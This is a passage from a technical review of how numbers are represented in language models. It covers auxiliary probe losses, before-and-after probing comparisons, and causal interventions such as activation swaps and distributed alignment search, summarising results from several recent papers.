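| Qwen3-8B | 96.19 | 99.00 | +2.81 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.75 | 90.25 | +2.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.44 | 94.56 | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.44 | 95.81 | −0.63 |

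One model contributes about half of the average gain. The other six gained 1.9 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered ten fewer of the 1,600 test questions correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same is true of Llama-2-7B's gain of two questions.

#### Why a loss on size didn't help

Yuchi and colleagues also tried adding the error of a probe for each number's size to the training loss. The best weight for this error was zero, even without the comparison loss. They presume it didn't help because the sizes were already very easy to read. They expect a size loss might do more for numbers in scientific papers, where their probes were much less accurate.

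The comparison loss may have helped by giving the model clearer feedback on the answer, rather than by improving its number representations. The label for this loss, which of the two numbers is larger, is also the answer to the question. The ordinary loss trains the model to write that answer token by token, and the two numbers in a pair, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, can start with the same token. The comparison loss directly signals which number is larger in every case.

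A new probe could not fully separate these explanations, but it would show whether the comparison had become easier to read. Yuchi and colleagues reported only answer accuracy after fine-tuning. They also note that they did not alter the model's representations while it was running to see how its answers would change.

### Giving the number its own position

The activation at a token position usually serves more than one purpose. In a string of digits, for example, the activation at one digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next one. Some designs add a position where the model can prepare a number before writing it.

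#### A space before each digit

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, put a space token between the digits in four-digit multiplication problems, so that 0123 became 0 1 2 3. Three models trained on this format got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, while a model trained without spaces got 1%. The training used no auxiliary loss and no written steps.

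The model predicts each digit of the answer from the space before it. The activations at that space form a ring, and the angle around the ring corresponds to the carry into the column. Satariyan and colleagues found this by mapping the activations and tested it with interventions, but they did not fit a new probe to measure how accurately the carry could be read from them.

Their result shows that a transformer can learn four-digit multiplication without supervision of its running sums. The comparison with Bai and colleagues is loose, because these models had six layers and a million training examples. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The spaces may give each digit a free position, add room for computation or make the columns easier to align. Changing the format is still easier than adding a loss, so it makes sense to try it first.

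#### A token for the value

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) puts a special number token before every number. In "they have 14 apples", a small network f computes the token's vector from the value 14, so the model receives the whole value before it reads the digits.

This is harder when the model writes a number, since it doesn't yet have the value. A second small network then computes a vector p(h) from h, the activation just before the number token, and this vector replaces f(14). The training loss has three parts:

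L = L₁ + L₂ + 0.5 × (1 − cos(p(h), f(x))).

- L₁ is the ordinary loss when the number token gets the true vector f(x).
- L₂ is the ordinary loss when it gets the model's own estimate p(h).
- The last part measures the angle between the two vectors and is zero when they point in the same direction.

With L₁ alone, the model could copy the number from the vector f(x), which it won't have when it writes answers on its own. Adding L₂ trains it under the conditions it will face in use, but requires a second pass through the model for every example, so training takes twice as much compute.

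Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 21.9 million problems, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between notations, with numbers of up to seven digits. The standard model answered 68.7% of problems exactly right, compared with 72.4% for the best version with number tokens. On multiplication, the standard model scored 24.5% and the version with number tokens scored 36.7%. A competing method that trains the model to write the number of digits before each number reached 54.5% on multiplication but only 63.3% overall.

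They evaluated the answers but did not report a fresh probe for the value. They also did not test a number token with a fixed vector, which would have separated the effect of the value from the effect of an extra position.

### Auxiliary heads for digits and carries

Of the papers discussed here, only Barman, Naim and Asher's *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports fitting a fresh probe after training. They fine-tuned language models on addition with several auxiliary heads. At each number token of the answer, heads predicted the token's digits and their place in the number. Other heads predicted the answer's length and pattern of carries.

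They also changed the input by adding a vector to the usual vector of each number token. The added vector encodes the full number through its logarithm, its sign, and waves with periods of 10, 100 and other powers of ten. The model still wrote its answers as ordinary text.

Afterwards, Barman and colleagues fitted ridge probes at the position just before the answer, using 9,000 sums of numbers below 1,000 for training and 3,000 others for testing. The probes predicted the remainder of the sum after division by various numbers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were:

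| Remainder of a + b after division by | Guessing (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With auxiliary heads and number vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 25.4 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.7 | 84.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

The last digit of the sum can be recovered with better than 84.8% accuracy. The digit's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine it, so combining the readouts of those two remainders would give the right digit about 96% of the time.

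The model must have combined the two numbers, because a linear probe can't produce these results by adding the inputs itself. If b is unknown, every last digit of a + b is equally likely whatever a is, and the same holds with a and b swapped. A weighted sum of separate features of a and b therefore can't predict the last digit.

Despite the low probe scores after ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 94.4% of sums right within its training range. It must therefore have worked out the last digit at a later position or stored it in a form that these probes couldn't read.

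#### Readable sums and longer numbers

Better readability did not give the model a general method for addition. Both versions of Llama-3.2-1B had trained on numbers of up to 15 digits:

| Length of the numbers | Ordinary fine-tuning, sums correct (%) | With auxiliary heads and number vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 digits | 94.44 | 97.69 |
| 16–17 digits | 0.10 | 26.65 |
| 18–19 digits | 0.00 | 0.10 |

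The probes covered only numbers below 1,000, so they do not show whether the last digit remained readable for 18-digit numbers. The model may have failed to represent such long numbers, or it may have represented them and failed to add them.

Marking each digit's place in its number, instead of using auxiliary heads and number vectors, helped more with long numbers. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested it on numbers of 23 and 24 digits. The model got 34.2% of sums right with the digits marked and no auxiliary heads, compared with 10.35% with auxiliary heads and number vectors.

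The heads and the number vectors were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Training one model with only the heads and another with only the vectors would let us measure the effect of each.

#### Training on written steps instead of numbers

An auxiliary head can also predict text. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes a model that produces a fixed number of reasoning vectors before it answers. During training, a separate decoder learns to write one step of the solution from each vector. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) includes a variant in which the decoder writes each step from a block of several vectors. After training, the model runs without the decoder.

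Written steps are useful when a solution involves many different quantities, but they are a weaker guarantee that the vector contains any one number. In the second design, the decoder predicts each token of a step given the correct earlier tokens. For the step "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", it can compute the 9 from "16 − 3 − 4 =", so the vector has to contain the inputs and the operations but not necessarily the result. A numerical probe head is safer if the result itself must be readable from the vector.

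### Choosing the settings

The target should be a value that is needed for the answer and that a probe can't already read well from the original model. Running sums met both conditions in the failing multiplication model. Number sizes in the comparison task met only the first, since a probe could already read them well. A good target also contains all the information the next step requires. For example, a running sum determines both the digit and the carry.

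One target may still not be enough. Juan and colleagues studied how pretrained models multiply a two-digit number by a one-digit number. Changing the stored running sum for the tens column influenced the answer, but did not by itself produce the complete intended answer. The roles of the running sums and the final product also changed from layer to layer.

The probe head should be early enough that the remaining layers can still use the value. Yuchi and colleagues chose 90% depth, which leaves about three layers in a 32-layer model. In Bai and colleagues' model, only the last feed-forward block and the output step came after the probe heads. These two cases are too different to give a general rule, so searching over several depths is worthwhile.

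A linear probe head is usually the best one to start with, because a large neural network used as the head could compute the value itself, lowering the auxiliary loss without changing the model much.

The weight β depends on the scale of the target. If a probe head predicts 0 for a running sum of 80, the squared error is 6,400. Assigning equal probability to ten digits gives an ordinary loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. With equal weights, the model would at first learn little except running sums. Subtracting the target's mean and dividing by its standard deviation reduces the starting error to about 1 and makes values of β easier to compare across tasks.

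It also helps to fit the probe head to the original model before joint training, as Yuchi and colleagues did, because a head with random weights would at first push the activations in a random direction.

To measure what the auxiliary loss contributes, researchers need a second model trained on the same data without it. The comparison is fair only if they tune the second model's learning rate separately. It is also better to train each model several times, since three runs of the same design differed by as much as 11 points in Satariyan and colleagues' work.

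### Signs of failure

If the probe head's error falls but the answers don't improve, the later layers may not be using the value. The value may also have been available before this training, as the sizes probably were for Yuchi and colleagues. Fitting a probe to the original model checks for this. If the value is new but unused, moving the probe head to an earlier layer gives the model more layers in which to use it.

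If the probe head does well on training problems but a newly trained probe does badly on new numbers, the model has probably memorized the targets. Training on more varied numbers is then likely to help more than increasing β.

A rise in the ordinary loss suggests that β is too large or that the target doesn't belong at that position. In *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), a model processes each token in several streams of activations, and the last stream predicts the next token. Training only the last stream to predict worked better than training the intermediate streams to predict as well. When not trained to predict, the intermediate streams kept a wider range of possible next tokens open. Training an early position to represent one answer may therefore interfere with useful computation.

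If training also adjusts the target, an auxiliary loss can decrease without the model encoding the value. In the design with number tokens, the network f could give every number nearly the same vector, which would make the angle between p(h) and f(x) tiny for every number. The ordinary loss discourages this because distinct vectors help the model write the right digits. A simple check is to measure whether the vectors for different numbers are still far apart.

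Finally, accuracy may collapse just outside the training range, as it did for longer additions. Researchers should hold out both longer numbers and new numbers within the training range, and run the fresh probe on both sets. If the probe can still read the value for longer numbers but the model's answers are wrong, the problem is in how the model uses the value. If the probe can't read it, the auxiliary training didn't generalize to longer numbers.

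## Separating new information from information made easier to read

Barman and colleagues found that training with auxiliary heads and number vectors made the last digit of a sum much easier for a probe to read than ordinary fine-tuning did. An improvement like this shows that training changed the activations, but not whether it added the digit or only made it easier to read. The digit may already have been in the activations, in a form the probe couldn't read or at a position it didn't cover. To find out, a researcher has to probe the model in the same way before and after training.

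### Three explanations for a better score

Suppose a model multiplies badly until a researcher trains it on running sums. Its answers improve, and so does the score of a linear probe for the running sum. There are three possible explanations:

- A new route: the running sum was already readable somewhere in the old model, but it didn't reach the answer. Training connected the two.
- A new form: the old model held the running sum in a form that a linear probe can't read, such as a circle, and training straightened it out.
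- A new value: the old model held the digits but never combined them, and the trained model does.

Activations that identify the prompt already determine every value that follows from it. So calling a value "new" has to mean that no reasonable probe could read it from the old model at any layer or position where the task needs it.

### The before-and-after comparison

The comparison needs an old probe, fitted to the untouched model, and a fresh probe, fitted to the trained model. Scoring each probe on both models gives four results.

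| Probe fitted to | Scored on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | What was readable before training |
| Trained model | Trained model | What is readable now |
| Old model | Trained model | Whether the value kept its direction and scale |
| Trained model | Old model | Whether the old model already held the value along the new direction |

Both probes need the same design and the same amount of data. The test numbers must be new to both the model and the probes, because a model that had memorized its training sums would otherwise appear to compute them.

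If a linear probe can read the value from the trained model, the old model's scores separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Linear probes on the old model | Other probes on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| New route | High at some layer and position | High at some layer and position |
| New form | Low everywhere | High at some layer and position |
| New value | Low everywhere | Low everywhere |

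The search should cover positions with and without the auxiliary loss. If the score rises only at the trained position, and the value could already be recovered from another position in the old model, training has probably just moved it there. If scores also rise at earlier positions, the model has changed how it computes the value.

#### Training on shuffled targets

Training also teaches a model the prompt format and the usual range of the answers, and both can raise scores. To measure this effect, a researcher can train another copy of the model with the same inputs, loss and number of steps, but with shuffled targets. Only the improvement beyond what this copy achieves depends on the true values.

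The shuffling should give each example the target of another example chosen at random. Replacing every 7 with a 3 and every 3 with a 9 isn't enough, because the model can still use the original digit to predict its replacement. For example, in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each continent a random animal, so that Paris, being in Europe, was labeled "crab". After fine-tuning on some of the places, the models could often name the right animal for places they hadn't been fine-tuned on.

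A probe for the animals would have worked exactly as well on the untouched models as a probe for the continents, because the two differ only in their labels. The models already grouped the places this way, so only the animal names were new to them.

Across 70 such relations, the accuracy of a linear probe before fine-tuning correlated with the model's performance on held-out items afterwards, at 0.87 to 0.92 within each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the items were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training items. These results are correlational and concern categories, but they suggest that fine-tuning builds largely on what is already linearly readable.

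### How much the frozen model already had

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) expressed the before-and-after comparison as a single ratio in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. The model's task was to identify who did what to whom. For example, given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", it had to mark "the dog".

They pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and measured performance in three conditions. In the frozen condition, the transformer layers stayed fixed and a linear output layer learned the task. In the random condition, the layers were fixed at random weights. In the fully trained condition, everything learned the task. Then

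ratio = (frozen − random) ÷ (fully trained − random).

A ratio of 1 means the frozen model already supports the full score, and 0 means it does no better than a random network. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

| Weights in the transformer layers | Random (%) | Frozen (%) | Fully trained (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
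| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

For the smallest model, the frozen score is 12.2 points above the random score and the fully trained score is 20.4 points above it, so the ratio is 12.2 ÷ 20.4 = 0.60. For the largest model, the ratio is 18.6 ÷ 39.7 = 0.47.

The larger frozen models beat the random network by more, but the ratio falls with size because full training improved the larger models by even more. A lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that less was readable before training, so it's best to report all three scores alongside it. The ratio also doesn't show whether the remaining 0.53 in the largest model comes from a new form or from new values. The same formula works for numbers, with R² in place of F1.

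The ratios are harder to interpret because the vectors for the input tokens kept learning in the frozen condition. They were left trainable because the prompts used a separator token that the models had never seen in that role. In the smallest model, these vectors make up nearly nine tenths of the weights. They also kept learning in the random condition, so subtracting the random score removes part of their effect. But retraining them might raise the score more with pretrained layers than with random ones. Griffiths and Musolesi also probed models with all their weights frozen and got F1 scores of 10 to 26%, but those probes had only 500 training examples, so their scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

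### Finding an upper reference

The ratio also depends on how well the fully trained model does. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) used models trained directly on the hidden quantity as the upper reference. In one group of tasks, binary digits arrive one at a time, and the hidden quantity is the remainder when the number so far is divided by k. If k is 5 and the digits are 1, 0, 1, the number goes from 1 to 2 to 5, so the remainder goes from 1 to 2 to 0. The agent chooses some of the digits and gets a reward only if the final remainder is 0.

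Allchin trained some small recurrent networks on the reward alone and others with an auxiliary loss for predicting the true remainder, then used a linear probe to try to read the remainder from both. With k = 3, the probe's gain over guessing was 99% as large for the reward-only networks as for those with the auxiliary loss. With k = 11, it was 31% as large. Networks of this type predicted the remainder perfectly when Allchin trained them on it directly, so they were able to represent it, but they often failed to learn it from the reward alone.

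The upper reference was much less certain for language models. Allchin trained a LoRA on Qwen2.5 models to predict the remainder directly, and measured recovery as the share of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that the model closed. With k = 5 and eight digits, the trained 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.53, almost no better than a linear probe on the frozen model. The probe was 61% accurate, where guessing gives 20%, so its recovery was (0.61 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.51.

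With 24 digits, the LoRA's recovery was 0.17 to 0.19 in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Allchin calls these figures "achieved recovery" because they show only what one training run per setting reached. The models might be able to hold more. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean either that the frozen model was good or that the upper reference was poor.

The frozen model's score is also a necessary baseline for judging a trained model. Before reinforcement learning on the same eight-digit task, the probe scored 41 points above chance. After training, it scored 30 to 43 points above chance in three runs, so the scores after training are not by themselves evidence of successful learning.

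### Finger angles that a model could not write down

In Shkolnikov's study of hand photographs, most of the information was readable before training. The target was the average bend of each finger, in degrees. Shkolnikov compared a linear probe on each frozen vision-language model with the model's text answers before and after LoRA training on 2,000 images.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, average error | Gemma 3 4B, average error |
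|---|---|---|
| Written answer, no examples | 39.3° | – |
| Written answer, three examples in the prompt | 20.0° | – |
| Written answer after LoRA training | 7.45° | 6.51° |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 7.28° | 6.59° |

The paper's headline 3.3-fold gap between text and probe compares Qwen's 20.0° in text with the 6.14° of a probe on SigLIP 2, an image encoder that doesn't write text. The gap between Qwen's text and a probe on Qwen itself is 2.7-fold.

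Even that gap overstates how much Qwen failed to report. The standard deviation is 13.0 to 16.2° for the angles of four fingers and 4.9° for the thumb's. If the angles follow a bell curve, always guessing each finger's average would give a mean error of only 9 to 11°. The error in Qwen's written answers was about twice that, so they evidently didn't reflect which angles are typical. Learning the typical angles could account for roughly 9 to 11 of the 12.5 degrees by which LoRA training reduced the error. Training on shuffled angles would have measured this directly, since it teaches the typical values but nothing about the individual picture. Shkolnikov shuffled the targets only when fitting probes, which tests the probe and not the training.

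The LoRA models' written answers had an R² of 0.30 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, which shows that the models learned to use the picture. The probes on the frozen models had higher R², 0.44 and 0.51, although the average errors were about the same. The written answers were usually close, but 9.1% of Qwen's and 6.4% of Gemma's missed by more than 20°, and R² penalizes large misses more heavily than average error does.

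A new route explains most of this, but the activations changed too. Shkolnikov fitted fresh probes to Gemma with and without the LoRA:

| Layer | Frozen model, R² | With LoRA, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.529 |
| 16 | 0.361 | 0.403 |
| 28 | 0.197 | 0.314 |
| 33 (last) | 0.181 | 0.283 |

The largest increases are in the late layers, where the frozen model had lost most of the signal. The new score at layer 28 is 0.314, still well below the 0.505 that a probe scored at layer 0 of the frozen model. The LoRA therefore mainly preserved information that the frozen model had at layer 0 and lost in later layers. Someone who probed only layer 28 might have concluded that training had added information about the fingers.

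The probes also missed some of what the model used. The written answers had an R² of 0.40, while the probe on the last layer, which read an average over all tokens, reached 0.28.

### Reference chains that became readable line by line

Training can also make a model compute something it didn't compute before, without teaching it a new skill. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) studied chains of references, where the target is a word, not a number. In the three-line chain "K = apple, B = K, D = B", the model has to answer "apple" when the program prints D. Each program mixed the lines of two or three chains. Thirteen pretrained models reliably followed chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines.

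The researchers froze Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and added a small trainable step before layer 14:

new h = s·h + BAh.

A reduces the activation h to eight numbers, B expands them back to full size, and s is a single number that stayed very close to 1. This is a rank-8 LoRA with 65,537 weights, less than 0.01% of the model. It works on each token separately, so only the frozen layers can move information between lines.

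On 24-line chains, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%. Part of this gain came from learning how to answer. In a separate comparison with two chains per program, the frozen model scored 17.5%, a LoRA at layer 14 scored 96.5%, and a LoRA at layer 26 scored 54.5%. The layer 26 LoRA had learned to name one of the two starting words, but it chose between them barely better than chance. Of the layer 14 LoRA's 79-point gain over the frozen model, about 37 points therefore came from learning the answer format and 42 from following the chain.

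#### What became readable

Jin and colleagues fitted linear probes to each line of a 16-line chain to predict which starting word that line traced back to. They counted a line as readable if the probe was at least 75% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. In the frozen model, the readable part of the chain reached line 4 at layer 17 and went no further. With the LoRA, it reached line 5 after layer 16, then lines 6, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 16 after layers 17 to 22.

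This growth is better explained by the model computing a new value than by the LoRA making an existing one easier to read. Blocking each line's attention to the line it referred to in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on six-line chains to 53%, about the level of guessing. Blocking the same attention in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 100%. If the LoRA had only made an existing result readable, the model wouldn't have needed to read the earlier lines again.

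But the frozen layers could already compute the result. The researchers repeated the LoRA training on checkpoints from an OLMo model's pretraining. With the LoRA, the model followed 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens and 23.7 lines after 336 billion. Without it, the model followed fewer than two lines at every checkpoint. In Ouro-1.4B, which runs the same 24 layers several times, a LoRA active only in the first pass let the unmodified later passes follow chains of about 25 lines.

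#### Where the change has to act

The LoRA's position mattered more than its size:

- Applied only to the tokens of the program, it kept the whole gain. On three mixed 16-line chains, the model chose the right starting word 82% of the time, compared with 78% when the LoRA acted on every token.
- Applied only to the final question, it let the model follow just two to four more lines.
- Moved from layer 20 to layer 21, it let the model follow 5.2 lines instead of 20.5. A second training run gave nearly the same drop.

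In all these experiments, the training signal came from the final answer, but the useful change happened at earlier tokens. Probing only the answer position would have shown that the correct word became readable there, but would have missed the steps that produced it. The late failures show that a LoRA can fail to produce a value because the layers that would compute it have already run.

### Using an old probe on a trained model

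If a probe fitted before further training still works afterwards, that suggests the model kept the value in the same place. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. The probes' training prompts used the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

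The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, directions for 38 unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation seems to reflect a general shift in the activations.

Little was lost because the old probe still picks up cos θ of the signal when the direction storing a quantity rotates by an angle θ. For 35°, that is 0.82. The classes move closer together on the probe's scale but mostly keep their order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

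The same rotation does more damage when the probe reads a number. Suppose an old probe read base-2 logarithms perfectly, but its readings are now only 0.82 times as far from the mean as they should be. Its R² is still 1 − 0.18² = 0.97. But if a number's logarithm is 3 above the mean, the probe now reads it 0.54 too low, so the recovered number is 31% too small. If the average reading has also shifted by one standard deviation of the logarithms, R² falls to −0.03, although the probe still ranks all the numbers correctly.

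An old probe can have a low R² on a trained model even when the value is still encoded along the same direction, because the scale or constant may have changed. To check, one can keep the old direction and refit only the scale and constant, which takes few examples. If this restores the score, the model still encodes the value along the old direction. If only a completely new probe restores it, the direction has changed.

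### Text positions and the answer position

Whether an old probe still works can depend on the token it reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with the post-trained versions that developers release as assistants. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing. A d′ of 1 means a random AI text gets a higher AI score than a random human text 76% of the time.

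Moving a probe between the base and the post-trained model worsened its score by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when the probe read the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the score worsened by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Newly trained probes still worked at the last token, but in four of the six model families they did less well on at least one set of texts after post-training. Post-training had changed how information was arranged at the last token and, in some models, had made it harder to read.

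The evidence that the text positions stayed the same is weaker than these averages suggest. On textbook summaries, 89% of the probe scores were already at the highest value the test could measure, so a small loss wouldn't show. Short chat messages gave a better test, with scores of 1.30 to 2.48, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

Laubrock also swapped activations between the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, and the version after supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, d′ was 0.43 for the base model's answers and −0.04 for the fine-tuned model's. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's layer 16 activations at the text tokens resulted in a d′ of −0.11. Using the activations at the tokens after the text instead raised d′ to 0.41. In the first 12 layers, however, the text tokens carried part of the difference between the models. A probe that transfers well shows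 only that the direction it reads is stable, and other changes at the same tokens can still affect the answer.

The good probe scores also do not show that the models had identified who wrote the texts. On the chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73, while the probes had a median score of 1.35.

#### A route that training repaired

The clearest case of a new route came from negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Linear probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this until after post-training. Someone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that post-training had taught the models to understand negation.

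#### Training with correct, random and unrelated labels

To test what the training labels contribute, Laubrock fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 7B on the same 20,000 conversations. Some copies got only the conversations, while others also got about 2,000 judgments of news texts with either correct authorship labels, random labels or labels based on how formal the text was. Another set got an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same texts, to show what practice with such judgments does by itself. Each condition had three copies.

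Correct labels improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, while the probes at the text tokens changed little. On chat messages, the same training reversed the answers, so that human messages looked more like AI ones. The reversed answers followed the readout of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the base model. Training had apparently connected the answer to an existing direction that distinguished AI from human writing in news but not in chats. A model trained to report a number in one format could fail in another for the same reason, even if a newly fitted probe can recover the number in both.

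## Testing whether the model uses the number

A probe can read a number that the model never uses. A value can stay in the residual stream long after the last layer that reads it, and attention can copy it to positions that no later step depends on. Interventions test whether the model uses the number by changing it during a run.

### A readable count with no effect

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer image model to count up to ten squares and rectangles. The model divides a picture into patches and computes an activation for each. It also has an extra position, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches and produces the prediction.

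In the last layers, a linear probe on a single patch containing an object could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy. But replacing that patch's activation with one from a picture with a different count did not change the prediction. After the final layer, the replacement cannot change the prediction, because the model computes it from the CLS token alone.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes read the count poorly from the object patches, yet replacing one patch's activation could change the prediction from 1 to 2. With more objects, the prediction moved toward the other picture's count but often didn't reach it. The patches evidently held only rough information about the total, and the model used it. Someone who chose the layer with the best probe score would have picked one where editing these patches has no effect.

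### Pushing and swapping

The simplest intervention pushes the activation along the probe's own direction. If the probe's weights are w, the direction is v = w/‖w‖, which has length 1, and the edit is

new h = h + αv.

Moving the activation a distance α along the probe's weight vector w raises the probe's readout by α‖w‖. If later layers use the same direction, the model's answer should rise too. Choosing α is difficult because a small value may have no effect and a large one may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

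A swap avoids this by taking the new value from another run. Let h be the activation in the run being edited and s the activation at the same place in a run with a different number. Then

new h = h + (v·s − v·h)v.

For example, take activations with only three entries and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

1. In the first run, h = (3, 4, 2), so v·h = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.
2. In the second run, s = (10, 5, 7), so v·s = 6 + 4 = 10.
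3. The new activation is (3, 4, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6, 8, 2).

The new activation has the second run's value, 10, along v and matches the first run's activation in every direction perpendicular to v. If the model's task is to add 3 to the number and the model relies on this direction, its answer should change from 8 to 13.

A number may occupy several directions. If the columns of a matrix R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the formula becomes

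new h = h + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀh).

#### Random directions of the same size

Any large enough edit to an activation can change the model's answer, so researchers compare its effect with that of edits along random directions. This comparison can easily be unfair, because a swap along a random direction barely changes the activation. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two activations typically differ along a random direction by only 1/64 of the total distance between them (64 is the square root of 4,096). A fair control lengthens the random edit to match the real one, or draws the random directions from those in which the activations vary most.

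In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing the directions of linear probes from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes had small effects, similar to those from removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

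An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the model may store a second copy of the value elsewhere or the edit may not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) therefore tests the edit at the position where the model gives its answer, because a working edit there should change the answer. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction at that position changed none of 400 answers, so the paper draws no conclusion from the pushes at other positions.

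### The best readout may be a poor handle

A probe's direction can be the wrong one to edit even when the model uses the number. Emneby and colleagues tested this with the birth years of people born in the 1900s. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts such as "[name] was born in 19", swapped activations between two people along one direction at layer 8, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's.

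| Direction | Squared error of the readout (guessing the mean = 1) | Typical error in the decade after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 2.7 decades |
| Direction trained to make swaps work | 0.69 | 2.5 decades |

The readout errors were measured on the same data used to fit the probes, which makes the probe fitted without a penalty look more accurate than it is. Swapping along that probe's direction was no better than leaving the activation unchanged. As explained earlier, such a probe puts large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary, so the activations for two people differ very little along the probe's direction.

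The last row comes from distributed alignment search, which keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts a direction until swapping along it gives the second run's answer. This direction gave the most control over the decade, but a readout along it explained only 31% of the variance in birth years. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by how well swaps work, which makes sense for a probe meant for interventions, but held-out error is still the better guide for a probe meant only to read a number.

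### Making a sum come out larger

Zhu and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on Mistral-7B as it added four-digit numbers. They first replaced whole activations with those from a run in which the first number was 9999. For 5678 + 1234, the model normally outputs 6912. Replacing the layer 8 activation at the digit 8 gave 6913, as if the first number had become 5679. A probe can read the full 9999 from the new activation, but the model used only the last digit from that position. Replacing the activation at the digit 5 gave 10912, the answer to 9678 + 1234.

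These replacements worked before about layer 14. After layer 20, replacing the activations at the digits did little, while replacing the activation at the last token of the prompt changed the answer.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed activations along the direction of a probe for the model's own answer. They used α = 2, edited six consecutive layers, and repeated the edit for every token the model generated. When they edited layers 14 to 19, the answer became larger in 73% of 1,000 problems. An edit that only scrambled the answer would also make it larger some of the time, so they compared this with pushes along a random direction and along the activation itself. Pushing along the probe's direction worked much better.

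The effect was crude, however. For 2936 + 3519 = 6455, the pushed model output 12515, and any output above 6455 counted as a success. Editing layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and editing layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455.

When they tried to set the answer to a chosen value, the method failed. To raise the readout by exactly δ, they used

new h = h + δw/‖w‖²,

and the model went on giving its original answer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the edit moved the activation out of its normal range. It may also have been too small. Its length is δ/‖w‖, so a probe with large weights reaches the new readout after a very short step. Their ridge penalty was light, which allows large weights. The experiments show that the direction influences the size of the answer, but not that the model reads its value the way the probe does.

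### A number hidden from the next digit

Juan and colleagues got much finer control in Gemma4-12B, a 48-layer Google model that accepts text and images. Its activations have 3,840 entries. The model added or subtracted whole numbers, with results from 0 to 99. Each problem appeared as text or as a picture of that text.

For each of the four combinations, the researchers used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions at layer 43, at the last position before the answer. Swapping activations between two problems along all 22 directions made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69 to 86% of cases.

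The directions differed between text and images. When the researchers used directions learned on text for images, or the reverse, they recovered only 53.2% of the effect on average for the same operation. After one rotation and one change of scale, they recovered 91.4%. The model therefore arranges the numbers in much the same way for both, but along different directions. A probe trained on text could fail on images for this reason alone.

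#### Nine directions for now and thirteen for later

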